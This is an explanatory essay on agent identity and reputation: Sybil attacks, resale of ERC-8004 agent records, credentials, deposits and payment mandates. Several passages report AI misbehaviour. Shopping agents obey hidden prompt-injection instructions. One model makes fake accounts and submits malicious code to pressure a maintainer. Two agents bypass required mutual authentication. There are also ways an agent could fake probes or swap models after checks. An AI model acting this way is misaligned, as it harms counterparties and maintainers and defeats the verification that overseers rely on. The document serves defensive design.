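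Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If five members' support is enough, an attacker who gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Members would also have to test newcomers at the same time. Otherwise, in a system with 1,000 honest members, an attacker with one ordinary computer could get 200 identities accepted by presenting a different one to each group of five.

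ERC-8004 requires neither puzzles nor vouching. A reviewer needs only a wallet and between a fraction of a cent and a few cents, so 300 good ratings could come from 300 customers or from one person who spent about 80 cents on Base.

### The price that honest newcomers pay

If new identities are easy to create, a dishonest agent can also abandon a bad record and start again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this affects cooperation between strangers who meet in pairs over many rounds. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other player loses one. If both cheat, neither gets anything.

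Full cooperation is possible when players can't change their names, because everyone can punish a player who cheated in the previous round. But if changing names is free, a player can cheat, collect the two points and return under a new name as a trusted newcomer.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers, who put up with it until they have a record of their own. A newcomer who meets an established player loses one point instead of gaining one. This two-point difference is more than the one extra point gained by cheating, so anyone who expects to stay long enough gains nothing by cheating and then changing names. The disadvantage is that honest newcomers are cheated too.

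Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement can achieve significantly more cooperation if the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. In theory, everyone could trust newcomers until someone first cheats and then stop cooperating forever, but a single mistake, such as a mistyped key, would end all cooperation.

They also consider charging an entry fee for each identity, which lets people trust newcomers but excludes those who can't afford it. They prefer a certificate provider that gives each person one pseudonym per community without revealing who they are. This would stop people from starting again under a new name, but wouldn't by itself stop them from handing the pseudonym to somebody else.

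In a market such as ERC-8004's, a new agent might build a reputation by accepting small jobs at low prices. Someone who buys an established agent skips this stage, so the purchase price works like an entry fee. A price of $300 deters a thief who expects to steal $200, but not one who expects to steal $1,000.

### What a good name earns

*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick et al., 2006) describes an experiment in which a dealer with a good record sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his usual eBay account and some under new accounts that he also controlled. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when buying from the established account.

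The same dealer made every sale, so the 8% was a premium for the account's record. A stranger who bought the account could have collected that premium too, at least until his own customers began leaving feedback. The experiment covered one dealer and one kind of cheap product, so it may be quite different for an agent that handles large payments.

In a second test, one or two negative ratings on a new account did not change what buyers would pay, but two earlier studies that Friedman and Resnick cite suggest that negative comments lower prices for at least some products.

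### Why good names reach bad sellers

*What's in a Name? Reputation as a Tradeable Asset* (Tadelis, 1999) models an economy in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the name changes owner. In this model, people always trade names, and there is no stable outcome in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would trust every firm with a good name and pay it more, so bad firms would have a reason to buy good names too.

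Tadelis (2001) found in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. An owner therefore gets the highest price for an agent when its record gives customers the least reason to be suspicious.

A seller who is about to retire has little reason to treat the last customers well, unless a good name can be sold afterwards. Friedman and Resnick mention a later model by Tadelis in which private sales of names preserve good behaviour. Filipovich (2000) disputes this benefit because, in the economies he examined, trade in names didn't improve the quality that buyers received and sometimes made it worse. Even if the prospect of a sale gives the old owner a reason to behave well, it doesn't protect customers who deal with the new one.

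ERC-8004 differs from these models because transfers of the token are public. If every customer checked for a recent transfer and trusted the agent less after finding one, a thief would pay less for the agent's name. But a customer who reads only the score can't tell that the owner has changed, just like the customers in Tadelis's model. Nobody else can tell either if the owner sells the private key instead of transferring the token.

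### How quickly an old check loses its value

Suppose a company's agent has confirmed who controls an account and then goes on dealing with it. The figures here are invented for illustration. Control of the account changes with a probability of 0.5% a month. Each deal earns the company $20 if the holder is unchanged and loses it $1,000 if not. After *t* months without a new check, the expected result in dollars is

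20 × 0.995^*t* − 1,000 × (1 − 0.995^*t*).

| Months since the last check | Chance of a change | Expected result of a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50% | +$14.90 |
| 3 | 1.49% | +$4.78 |
| 4 | 1.99% | −$0.25 |
| 6 | 2.96% | −$10.22 |
| 12 | 5.84% | −$39.54 |

The company breaks even when the chance of a change of holder reaches 20/1,020, or 1.96%, just under four months after the check. After that it should check again before dealing, even though the holder is still about 98% likely to be the same.

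A new check can be worthwhile earlier. After one month, a perfect check would be worth up to $5, because avoiding the 0.5% chance of losing $1,000 would raise the expected result from $14.90 to $19.90. Software can read a token's owner from the blockchain for much less, so an agent might as well check before every deal. A phone call to the supplier may cost more than $5 in staff time and make sense only after several months or before a larger payment.

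This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a new holder turns up at random and that the deal on offer has nothing to do with the change. In reality, a hijacker chooses when to strike. Suppose a hijacker is ten times as likely as an honest holder to propose a $1,000 deal in a given month. If such a proposal arrives one month after the check, the chance that control has changed is not 0.5% but

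(0.005 × 10) / (0.005 × 10 + 0.995 × 1) = 4.8%.

The expected result falls from a gain of about $15 to a loss of about $29. A patient hijacker could also complete several small jobs for the agent first, so that nothing seemed to have changed. Hijackers would also prefer accounts with good records to average ones, so the most trusted accounts may change hands more often than 0.5% a month.

The calculation is too pessimistic in counting every new holder as a thief. Many transfers of ERC-8004 tokens are harmless. An account associated with the platform Nookplot registered 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, apparently to distribute them to users. A transfer alone is weak evidence of a hijacking, as is a key change on Bluesky.

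### Models that read fake reviews, and one that made fake accounts

A language model may give weight to a seller's reputation even when no registry supports it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents search for businesses, question them and pay them. In some tests, a business tried to attract the agents with invented awards, false claims of popularity or instructions hidden in its text.

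Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the dishonest business when it used hidden instructions. The two smaller models also paid it more when it merely invented credentials or happy customers. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

Judging reviews more carefully would help against fake reviews but not against the sale of agent 4120. Its 300 ratings came from real customers and described real work, so even a very sceptical model would find nothing false in them. The model would need to know the date of the sale to notice the problem.

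Agents can create fake identities as well as be fooled by them. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the test is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

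Douceur's paper begins with a remark by the researcher Judith Donath that people can have as many online personas as they have "time and energy to create". An operator needs very little of either with an agent that can open accounts and write in different voices. A maintainer who gets complaints from ten accounts shouldn't assume they come from ten people.

### Showing or preventing transfers

The simplest defence is to show customers when an agent last changed hands. A marketplace could display "new owner since Monday" beside the score, and a company's agent could hold large payments until it had confirmed the change through another channel. This causes little trouble for honest sellers, and it suits software, which can read the whole transfer history every time. But the history can't show whether someone has sold the private key or changed the model behind the agent.

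*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension of ERC-8004, goes further and blocks transfers, so that a good record "cannot be sold to a successor that did not earn it". The owner can still sell the private key, however, and blocking transfers could make matters worse by encouraging these sales, which leave no trace. It would also stop a company from openly handing over an agent when it sells that part of its business.

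### Letting old feedback expire

Old ratings are weaker evidence about today's holder than recent ones. An agent could halve the weight of a rating every three months, so that one from a year ago counts for a sixteenth. But this discounts old ratings by the same amount whether or not the identity has been sold, and a buyer who cheats someone the day after the sale still benefits from last week's ratings at almost full weight.

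A related Ethereum proposal covers trust between holders of ENS names, which are readable names recorded on the blockchain. A new owner inherits the trust that others have placed in the name, so the proposal recommends short expiry dates to limit part of the risk. If each statement of trust lapses after 30 days, a buyer can use it for at most 30 days unless the issuer renews it. Issuers have to keep renewing their statements, and if they automate this without checking who owns the name, the expiry date no longer limits the risk.

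A more precise rule is to ignore praise from before the latest transfer but still count earlier complaints. Otherwise an owner with a bad record could clear it by transferring the token to another wallet of his own. ERC-8004's summary function can filter a counterparty's feedback by reviewer and label but not by date, so an agent applying this rule would have to read the individual records and calculate the score itself. An honest owner who moves the token to a safer wallet would also lose his good ratings, though he could avoid this with regular customers by proving through another channel that nothing else had changed.

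### Deposits

A deposit gives a dishonest agent something to lose besides its name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can keep working honestly or steal the money customers have entrusted to it and start again. In the model, a good record brings future business, which is a reason to stay honest, but it also attracts more money immediately, so there is more to steal.

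Ignoring future income and the cost of doing good work, the deposit needed to remove the temptation, as a share of the money entrusted to the agent, is

(*s* − *f* − *R*/*V*) / (1 − *a*).

Here *s* is the share of the money the agent could steal, *f* is its normal fee, *R* is the cost of starting again, *V* is the most money customers entrust to it in one period, and *a* is the cost of tying up each dollar of the deposit. Suppose the agent handles $10,000, could steal all of it, charges 5%, would need $500 to start again and loses two cents on each dollar it deposits. The required share is (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) / 0.98, or about 92%, so the agent has to deposit roughly $9,200.

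A deposit that large is a heavy burden for an honest business, but a smaller one is enough if the agent has future income to lose. If theft would also cost the agent $4,000 in later profits, a deposit of about 51% would be enough. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits make honest work less profitable and can affect how much effort an agent puts into it. They don't model a sale of the identity.

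After a sale, the deposit has to come from the buyer. If the seller could withdraw his money and transfer the token the same day, customers might keep relying on a deposit that no longer existed. A marketplace could require a new deposit before the agent's next job. If the owner sells the private key instead, the buyer may also get control of the old deposit, but he will probably have paid for it, so he still has money to lose.

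### Weighting ratings by who gives them

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average score with the median, limiting how much any one reviewer can contribute, and treating wallets with the same funder as one reviewer. A median stops a single extreme score from ruining an agent's record. It offers less protection against many fake ratings, because the average rated agent on Base has only 4.3 records. Five fake ratings would outnumber them and cost less than two cents. Grouping wallets by funder makes this harder, but attackers could get around it by funding each wallet from a different source.

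The researchers also want each rating to refer to a real payment or task. This would exclude nearly all current feedback, probably for good reason, since at most 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that such agents usually accept. But an owner can hire his own agent from another wallet, making a real payment that comes back to him, minus fees. They therefore suggest that influencing a score should cost more when more money depends on it. For instance, a reviewer could put down a deposit and lose it if someone proves the rating false.

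An agent can also choose to count ratings only from reviewers it already trusts. ERC-8004's summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers whose scores it wants, but a newcomer may not know whom to list. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that agents rarely rate each other and that most feedback comes from ordinary wallets, so a newcomer has few established agents whose ratings it could start from.

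*AgentValve* (2026) limits the money at risk instead of trying to produce a reliable score. Participants state how much money they would trust others with, and these amounts cap what anyone can lose to a group of fake identities. If honest participants extend a total of $50 of trust to the group, its members can't increase that amount by creating a thousand more identities or praising each other.

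This limits Sybil attacks better than a score does, but it doesn't by itself detect a change of control. If a long-standing customer trusts agent 4120 with $50 and the owner sells the agent, the buyer can take the $50. The $50 limit keeps the loss small as long as the customer notices the sale before raising the limit.

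## Verifiable credentials for agents: the Berlin prototype and AgentDID

An agent's good ratings on ERC-8004 may all come from one person with many wallets. A verifiable credential is a signed statement from one issuer, such as a company register, and whoever checks it can decide whether to trust that issuer. But a credential describes its holder on the day the issuer signed it, and the agent can later get a new operator, model or set of instructions.

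### Issuer, holder and verifier

The *issuer* checks a claim and signs it. The *holder* keeps the signed credential and shows it on request. The *verifier* checks the issuer's signature and decides whether to rely on the claim. Checking the signature requires only the issuer's public key, so the verifier doesn't have to contact the issuer each time.

Suppose the paying company's buying agent meets a selling agent that claims to act for Supplier Ltd, a registered company. Two credentials would support this. In the first, the company register states that Supplier Ltd exists and gives the company's DID, the permanent identifier that leads to its public keys. In the second, Supplier Ltd states that the selling agent, which has its own DID, may take orders until 31 December. The following exchange adapts a procedure from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, and adds a revocation list:

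1. The buying agent sends a new random value and asks for both credentials.
2. The selling agent puts the credentials and the random value into one message, called a *presentation*, and signs it with its private key.
3. The buying agent looks up the selling agent's DID, checks the signature with the public key it finds there, and confirms that the random value is the one it sent.
4. It confirms that the register is on its list of trusted issuers and signed the first credential. It then checks that Supplier Ltd signed the second, and that the second names the DID of the agent it is talking to.
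5. It checks that neither credential has expired.
6. It looks up both credentials in their issuers' revocation lists, which show credentials that the issuers have withdrawn early.

Credentials aren't secret, because everyone who has checked one has seen a copy. A thief with copies of both would pass the checks on the issuers' signatures, the expiry dates and the revocation lists, since the documents are genuine. But if he claims the selling agent's DID, he fails step 3, because he can't sign the new random value with that agent's key. He can sign with his own key under his own DID, but then he fails step 4, because the credential names a different DID.

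A cleverer thief could pose as a customer, forward the verifier's random value to the real selling agent, and pass the signed answer back to the verifier. To prevent this, the presentation should also name the intended verifier, as Web Bot Auth signatures name the intended website. AgentDID's procedure checks a random value and a timestamp but doesn't mention the verifier's name.

The stranger who claimed @supplier in April would have had neither credential. But he could have registered a similarly named company and obtained genuine credentials for it, so the buying agent should compare its registration number with the one in the contract.

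### The Berlin prototype

In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) at Technische Universität Berlin built a system in which language models ran such an exchange themselves. They simulated two organisations, each with one agent that issued credentials and another that applied for them. Each organisation used a different software toolkit, since real companies are unlikely to choose the same one. A test ledger run by the Province of British Columbia held the public keys.

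A new agent started with a basic credential stating only that it was an agent of its organisation. It showed this to the issuing agent, which proved its own identity in return and then gave it a fuller credential, which could list its role and permissions, for instance. Agents from different organisations showed each other these fuller credentials before doing business. They couldn't use the basic ones because the keys for checking them were available only inside each organisation.

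Ordinary software made and checked the signatures, which a language model can't calculate by itself. The model did everything else, following the steps described in its prompt, choosing tools and passing the credentials along. The researchers gave it this role because a model can interpret claims written in free text and adapt the procedure to the situation, for example by having only one side authenticate.

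The researchers tested several OpenAI models, with 100 runs per model inside each organisation and 10 runs per model between the two. GPT-4.1 succeeded in nearly all runs between the organisations and inside one of them, but often failed inside the other, although the prompts were largely identical. The paper plots the completion rates but gives no exact figures, and describes the rates of all the models as having room for improvement. Ten runs are too few to establish reliability, because even ten successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four.

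Most failures were harmless. Some agents forgot data they already had, or waited forever after both sides had authenticated. Others damaged a credential while passing it along, by dropping or misspelling a required field, and the signature check correctly rejected it.

In one run, an agent failed to authenticate, and the two agents agreed that authentication in one direction was enough, although their prompts required both. The issuing agent then issued the credential. If the agent that failed was the applicant, it received a properly signed credential that later verifiers would have had no reason to doubt. The four models named in the paper account for 840 runs, so this was rare, but nobody in the tests was trying to persuade the issuer to make this exception, as an attacker would.

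Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have ordinary code pass the credentials along. The model would still decide when to start a conversation, what to disclose and how to interpret free text. Newer models would probably make fewer copying mistakes, but code would still be much faster, since looking up keys and running the tools took less than 1% of the total time. The free text also needs care, because whoever writes "this agent has always delivered on time" into a credential could also write instructions to the verifier's model.

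### AgentDID and an agent's current state

Xu and colleagues want a verifier to check an agent's current condition as well as its identity. They consider two attacks. In *identity forgery*, an attacker passes one agent off as another. In *state forgery*, an agent misreports its current condition, such as its workload or the tools it can use. They assume that the agent's creator and the issuers do their jobs properly.

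Each agent has two key pairs, much like a Bluesky account. The creator keeps an administrative key, which can change the agent's DID document, and the agent signs messages with an operational key.

Before signing a credential, the issuer confirms who created the agent and tries each of its tools. It can test the agent on standard tasks and record the score. It also checks which model the agent uses by sending a new prompt and searching the answer for a *watermark*, a hidden pattern that a model's developer builds into its text and that others can detect with public data.

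When two agents meet, the verifier checks identity and credentials and then sets up to two challenges:

- The *readiness probe* is a small task with a deadline. In the paper's example, the agent has to summarise a text, look up the date and calculate a hash of the text. Code checks the hash, and a language model judges whether the answer matches what the tools produced.
- The *context consistency check* compares the two sides' records of their conversation. Each side calculates a hash of its record, and the agent signs its own and sends it. If the hashes differ, one side may have lost part of the conversation, perhaps in a restart.

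The researchers measured the costs on an Ethereum test network:

| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Registering an agent's DID | 15.4 seconds and about $0.88 |
| Storing one credential | 1.23 kilobytes |
| Checking identity and credentials | About 6.5 seconds |
| Readiness probe | About the same |
| Context consistency check | Less than a second |

The dollar figure is an estimate based on average Ethereum prices in the year to November 2025. All the checks together took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents ran them or 50 pairs ran them at once. Most of that time was spent waiting for the blockchain and the model provider. The paper is about managing the identities of "millions of AI agents", and a test with 50 pairs is little evidence of how the system would perform at that scale. The delay is acceptable for a $2,000 invoice, but it would be too long for an agent that buys data many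 times a minute from sellers it has never met.

### When something changes behind a valid key

Suppose the selling agent passes every check on Monday. On Tuesday, Supplier Ltd switches it to a cheaper model, tells it to push overpriced stock, or hands the agent and its key to a contractor. After any of these changes, the key still works and the credentials are still valid.

AgentDID would probably miss all three changes. The issuer tests the model only when it issues the credential, and even then the agent could forward the test prompt to the model it claims to use and rely on another for its normal work. The readiness probe shows that whoever has the key can complete a small task, which the contractor could do too. The security proof defines readiness by what an outsider can observe, so an agent that fakes readiness perfectly counts as ready. The context check can cover only what both sides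 have seen, so it leaves out the seller's private instructions. A contractor who received the old conversations would also pass it.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) tries to close this gap with four layers of evidence. The first is a key and its DID. The second is a fingerprint of the model, including a hash of its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. The third is the agent's behaviour, such as response times and how often it refuses requests. The fourth is a delegation, signed by a responsible person, that states what the agent may do and until when.

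Outsiders cannot recheck the hash later, even though it looks like the strongest evidence about the model, because they would need the weights, which the owner keeps private. The public record will show the registered hash whatever model is running, so outsiders can detect a swap only through a change in behaviour.

In the paper's example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The alarm goes off if its response time moves by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A rise to 280 milliseconds triggers it, but a busy server could also cause that rise.

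Ramil and colleagues prove that their system detects every swap that moves some monitored measure past its limit. This nearly restates how the alarm works, and they acknowledge that they don't know which real attacks would move a measure that far. They report no experiments. Some of the model swaps that Kang and Hsu tested changed an agent's decisions in regulated fields, and monitoring response times might not have detected this.

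The design allows an agent to sign its own performance figures. The signature proves that the figures came from the agent, but not that they are true. Figures from the trading platform or from customers would be better evidence.

| What may have changed | What others can check or attest | What remains the holder's word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The owner signed a delegation that is still valid | That nobody else has the key |
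| Model | An issuer tested it at enrolment, and its behaviour hasn't visibly changed | That the same model is answering now |
| Instructions | The owner recorded a hash of the configuration | That the agent is using that configuration |
| Tools | They worked during the probe | That the agent will use them for the real job |
| Memory | Both sides have the same record of their conversation | What else the agent has been told |

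Delegation is the most useful of these layers against a change of operator. If Supplier Ltd has to renew the delegation every week with a key that the agent doesn't have, an agent that a contractor keeps without permission loses its authority within a week. If Supplier Ltd arranged the handover and keeps renewing, the buyer won't notice the change. But Supplier Ltd has still authorized, by signature, whatever the agent sells within its permissions, and for an ordinary purchase that matters more to the buyer than knowing which model wrote the offer.

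Some processors can sign a statement of which program they are running. A buyer could use this statement to check part of the right-hand column. Ramil and colleagues leave such hardware out so that their design works on ordinary machines.

### Payment mandates

The right agent, with the right model, can still buy the wrong thing. A payment mandate is a credential for a single act. Instead of stating that an agent acts for a company, it states that the agent may make a particular purchase. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 and won't be there when they go on sale:

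1. A screen that no language model controls shows the user the conditions, and the user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. This produces a signed *open mandate*. It contains the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent finds tickets, and the merchant signs a checkout listing the items and the price.
3. The agent signs a *closed mandate*, which contains a hash of that checkout.
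4. The merchant and the payment companies check, in ordinary code, that the purchase meets the user's conditions.

If the user is present, they approve the final purchase directly. Whether or not the user is present, the checkout and the payment have separate mandates, so each company sees only the information it needs.

Someone who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key. Nobody can use a closed mandate for a different purchase, because changing the items or the price changes the hash. The order that emptied Grok's wallet would have failed in such a system, because xAI had never signed any conditions.

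Users can sign a mandate themselves, but AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign for them. The merchant then has to trust that company's word that the user agreed.

The documentation forbids a shopping agent from approving several purchases with one open mandate. But it also treats such agents as potential attackers, so it would be safer for the payment companies to track used mandates and reject any that are reused.

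Mandates mainly protect merchants and payment companies against an agent that exceeds its authority, and do less to protect a buyer from an impostor. The stranger behind @supplier could sign a checkout with his own key, so the buying agent still has to verify whose key it is.

### What the standards bodies have finished

The formats are the most settled part. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, made version 2.0 of its credential format an official Recommendation in May 2025. Ramil and colleagues use that format for delegations and would combine it with OpenID Foundation specifications so that a person could log in with a phone and sign a delegation to an agent.

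These standards weren't written specifically for agents, but the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops replacements for passwords, has begun work on some that are. On 28 April, it announced that it was forming a working group on how agents authenticate, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI (FIDO Alliance, 2026). A second group, chaired by members from Visa and Mastercard, is working on payments. It will start from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, but it still has to evaluate and develop both, according to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

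NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how companies can apply existing standards to their own agents. The project would leave "external agents from untrusted sources", such as the selling agent in the example above, for later. The paper's list of standards covers logins, access rights and identities for programs inside a company, but not verifiable credentials.

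The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a listing for a conference session. The demonstration is still only planned, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page writes "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper has "AI".)

Many agents use something much weaker than a verifiable credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about the responses, describes people who give agents their own passwords or long-lived API keys. Anyone who copies such a key can use it, as with Moltbook's tokens. NIST points out that existing standards can tie a token to a private key, so developers could fix this without waiting for FIDO. This fix is harder for services that deal with the public, because they don't control their customers'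 agents and may not be able to tell an agent from a person.

### Who chooses the issuers

A verifier needs a list of issuers it trusts, and Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues leave open who should compile it. They suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which provides for official lists of trusted issuers for people and organisations, to cover agents that act for them.

Verifiable credentials could work well for a claim such as "Supplier Ltd is a registered company", because a public register already decides who is registered. It's less clear who should certify that an agent handles personal data properly or negotiates well. A buyer can make its own list of issuers it trusts, but a thief will apply to the least careful one. A very short list avoids this but gives the few issuers on it the power to shut a business out.

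### People without papers

Requiring company credentials excludes honest counterparties who can't get them, such as an unregistered street trader, a refugee without a passport or a firm whose national register isn't on the buyer's list. The Berlin and AgentDID papers don't discuss this.

Buyers can reduce the problem by asking only for what the deal requires. For a $20 translation, a key with a record of ten good jobs may be enough. For a larger job, the buyer could pay on delivery or ask for a deposit, though a deposit excludes people without savings.

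Ramil and colleagues let the person responsible for an agent identify themselves with something as simple as an email address or a DID. This lets many more people take part, but it weakens the accountability that the delegation layer is supposed to provide. They acknowledge that if an agent with a pseudonymous owner causes a loss, the system can't force the owner to pay more than the collateral already locked up.

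### Tracking across services

An agent that shows the same DID to every counterparty lets them link their records of it. Two suppliers could discover that they have the same customer and work out what it buys from each of them.

*Selective disclosure* helps with part of this. The issuer signs a separate hash of each field in the credential, with a random value mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents. The holder then reveals only the fields that the verifier needs, and the verifier can still check the signature. AP2 uses this to keep a user's other conditions from a merchant. But the revealed fields can identify the holder. In Ramil and colleagues' design, every disclosure includes the agent's DID, so the two suppliers could still match their records.

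The agent could use a different DID with each supplier. It would then need separate credentials for each DID, and it couldn't show a new supplier its good record with the others.

Checks on an agent's state reveal still more. Ramil and colleagues point out that response times might help a competitor guess how complex a trading agent's model is. Xu and colleagues also warn that repeated checks can expose how an agent works, but leave the problem for future research.

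Checking whether a credential has been revoked can also leak information. If the buying agent asks the issuer about one credential, the issuer learns who is dealing with whom. The agent can avoid this by downloading the whole revocation list.

### Slow revocation

A revocation list helps only after somebody has noticed the problem, and then the news still has to reach every verifier.

Ramil and colleagues work out the timing of revocation for a trading agent on a blockchain. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait for 64 blocks, about 13 minutes. A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final, so the owner has to revoke within the first 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to stop the trade. The paper's proof allows the owner the full 13 minutes, but the researchers acknowledge in their own example that a revocation at block 50 might not become final in time.

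Short expiry dates are the main alternative. A stolen credential that lasts an hour is useless after that hour, even if nobody notices the theft, unless the thief can renew it. But an issuer with 1,000 agents would have to sign 24,000 credentials a day, and a two-hour server failure would leave all of the agents without valid credentials. AgentDID's procedure checks expiry dates but doesn't mention revocation. The agent's creator can make a stolen key useless by replacing it in the DID document. But if Supplier Ltd withdrew the selling agent's authority early, a verifier following the procedure would still accept the credential until it expired.

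A buyer can combine the two, for example by accepting a credential that is a few days old for a small order but asking for one signed within the past hour before a large payment.

### Issuers deceived at enrolment

If an issuer signs a false claim, the claim still passes every later check. AgentDID's security proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes issuers are honest and careful.

A dishonest operator could pass the paper's enrolment checks. To find out who created an agent, the issuer can look for a DID on a website whose owner has proved control of the domain. A stranger who bought Supplier Ltd's lapsed domain could publish his own DID there and pass. He could also run an excellent model during the performance tests and a cheaper, worse one afterwards. Monitoring behaviour, as Ramil and colleagues propose, might reveal the change of model but not the false identity, because an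 agent that is fraudulent from the start and behaves consistently has no earlier honest behaviour to compare with.

One deceived issuer can mislead thousands of verifiers, which makes issuers attractive targets. But thorough checks are also practical for an issuer, because it does them once for all verifiers. Before certifying that an agent acts for Supplier Ltd, it could call the company to confirm, using a phone number from an official record that predates the application. A buying agent with 200 orders a day couldn't make that call for each one.
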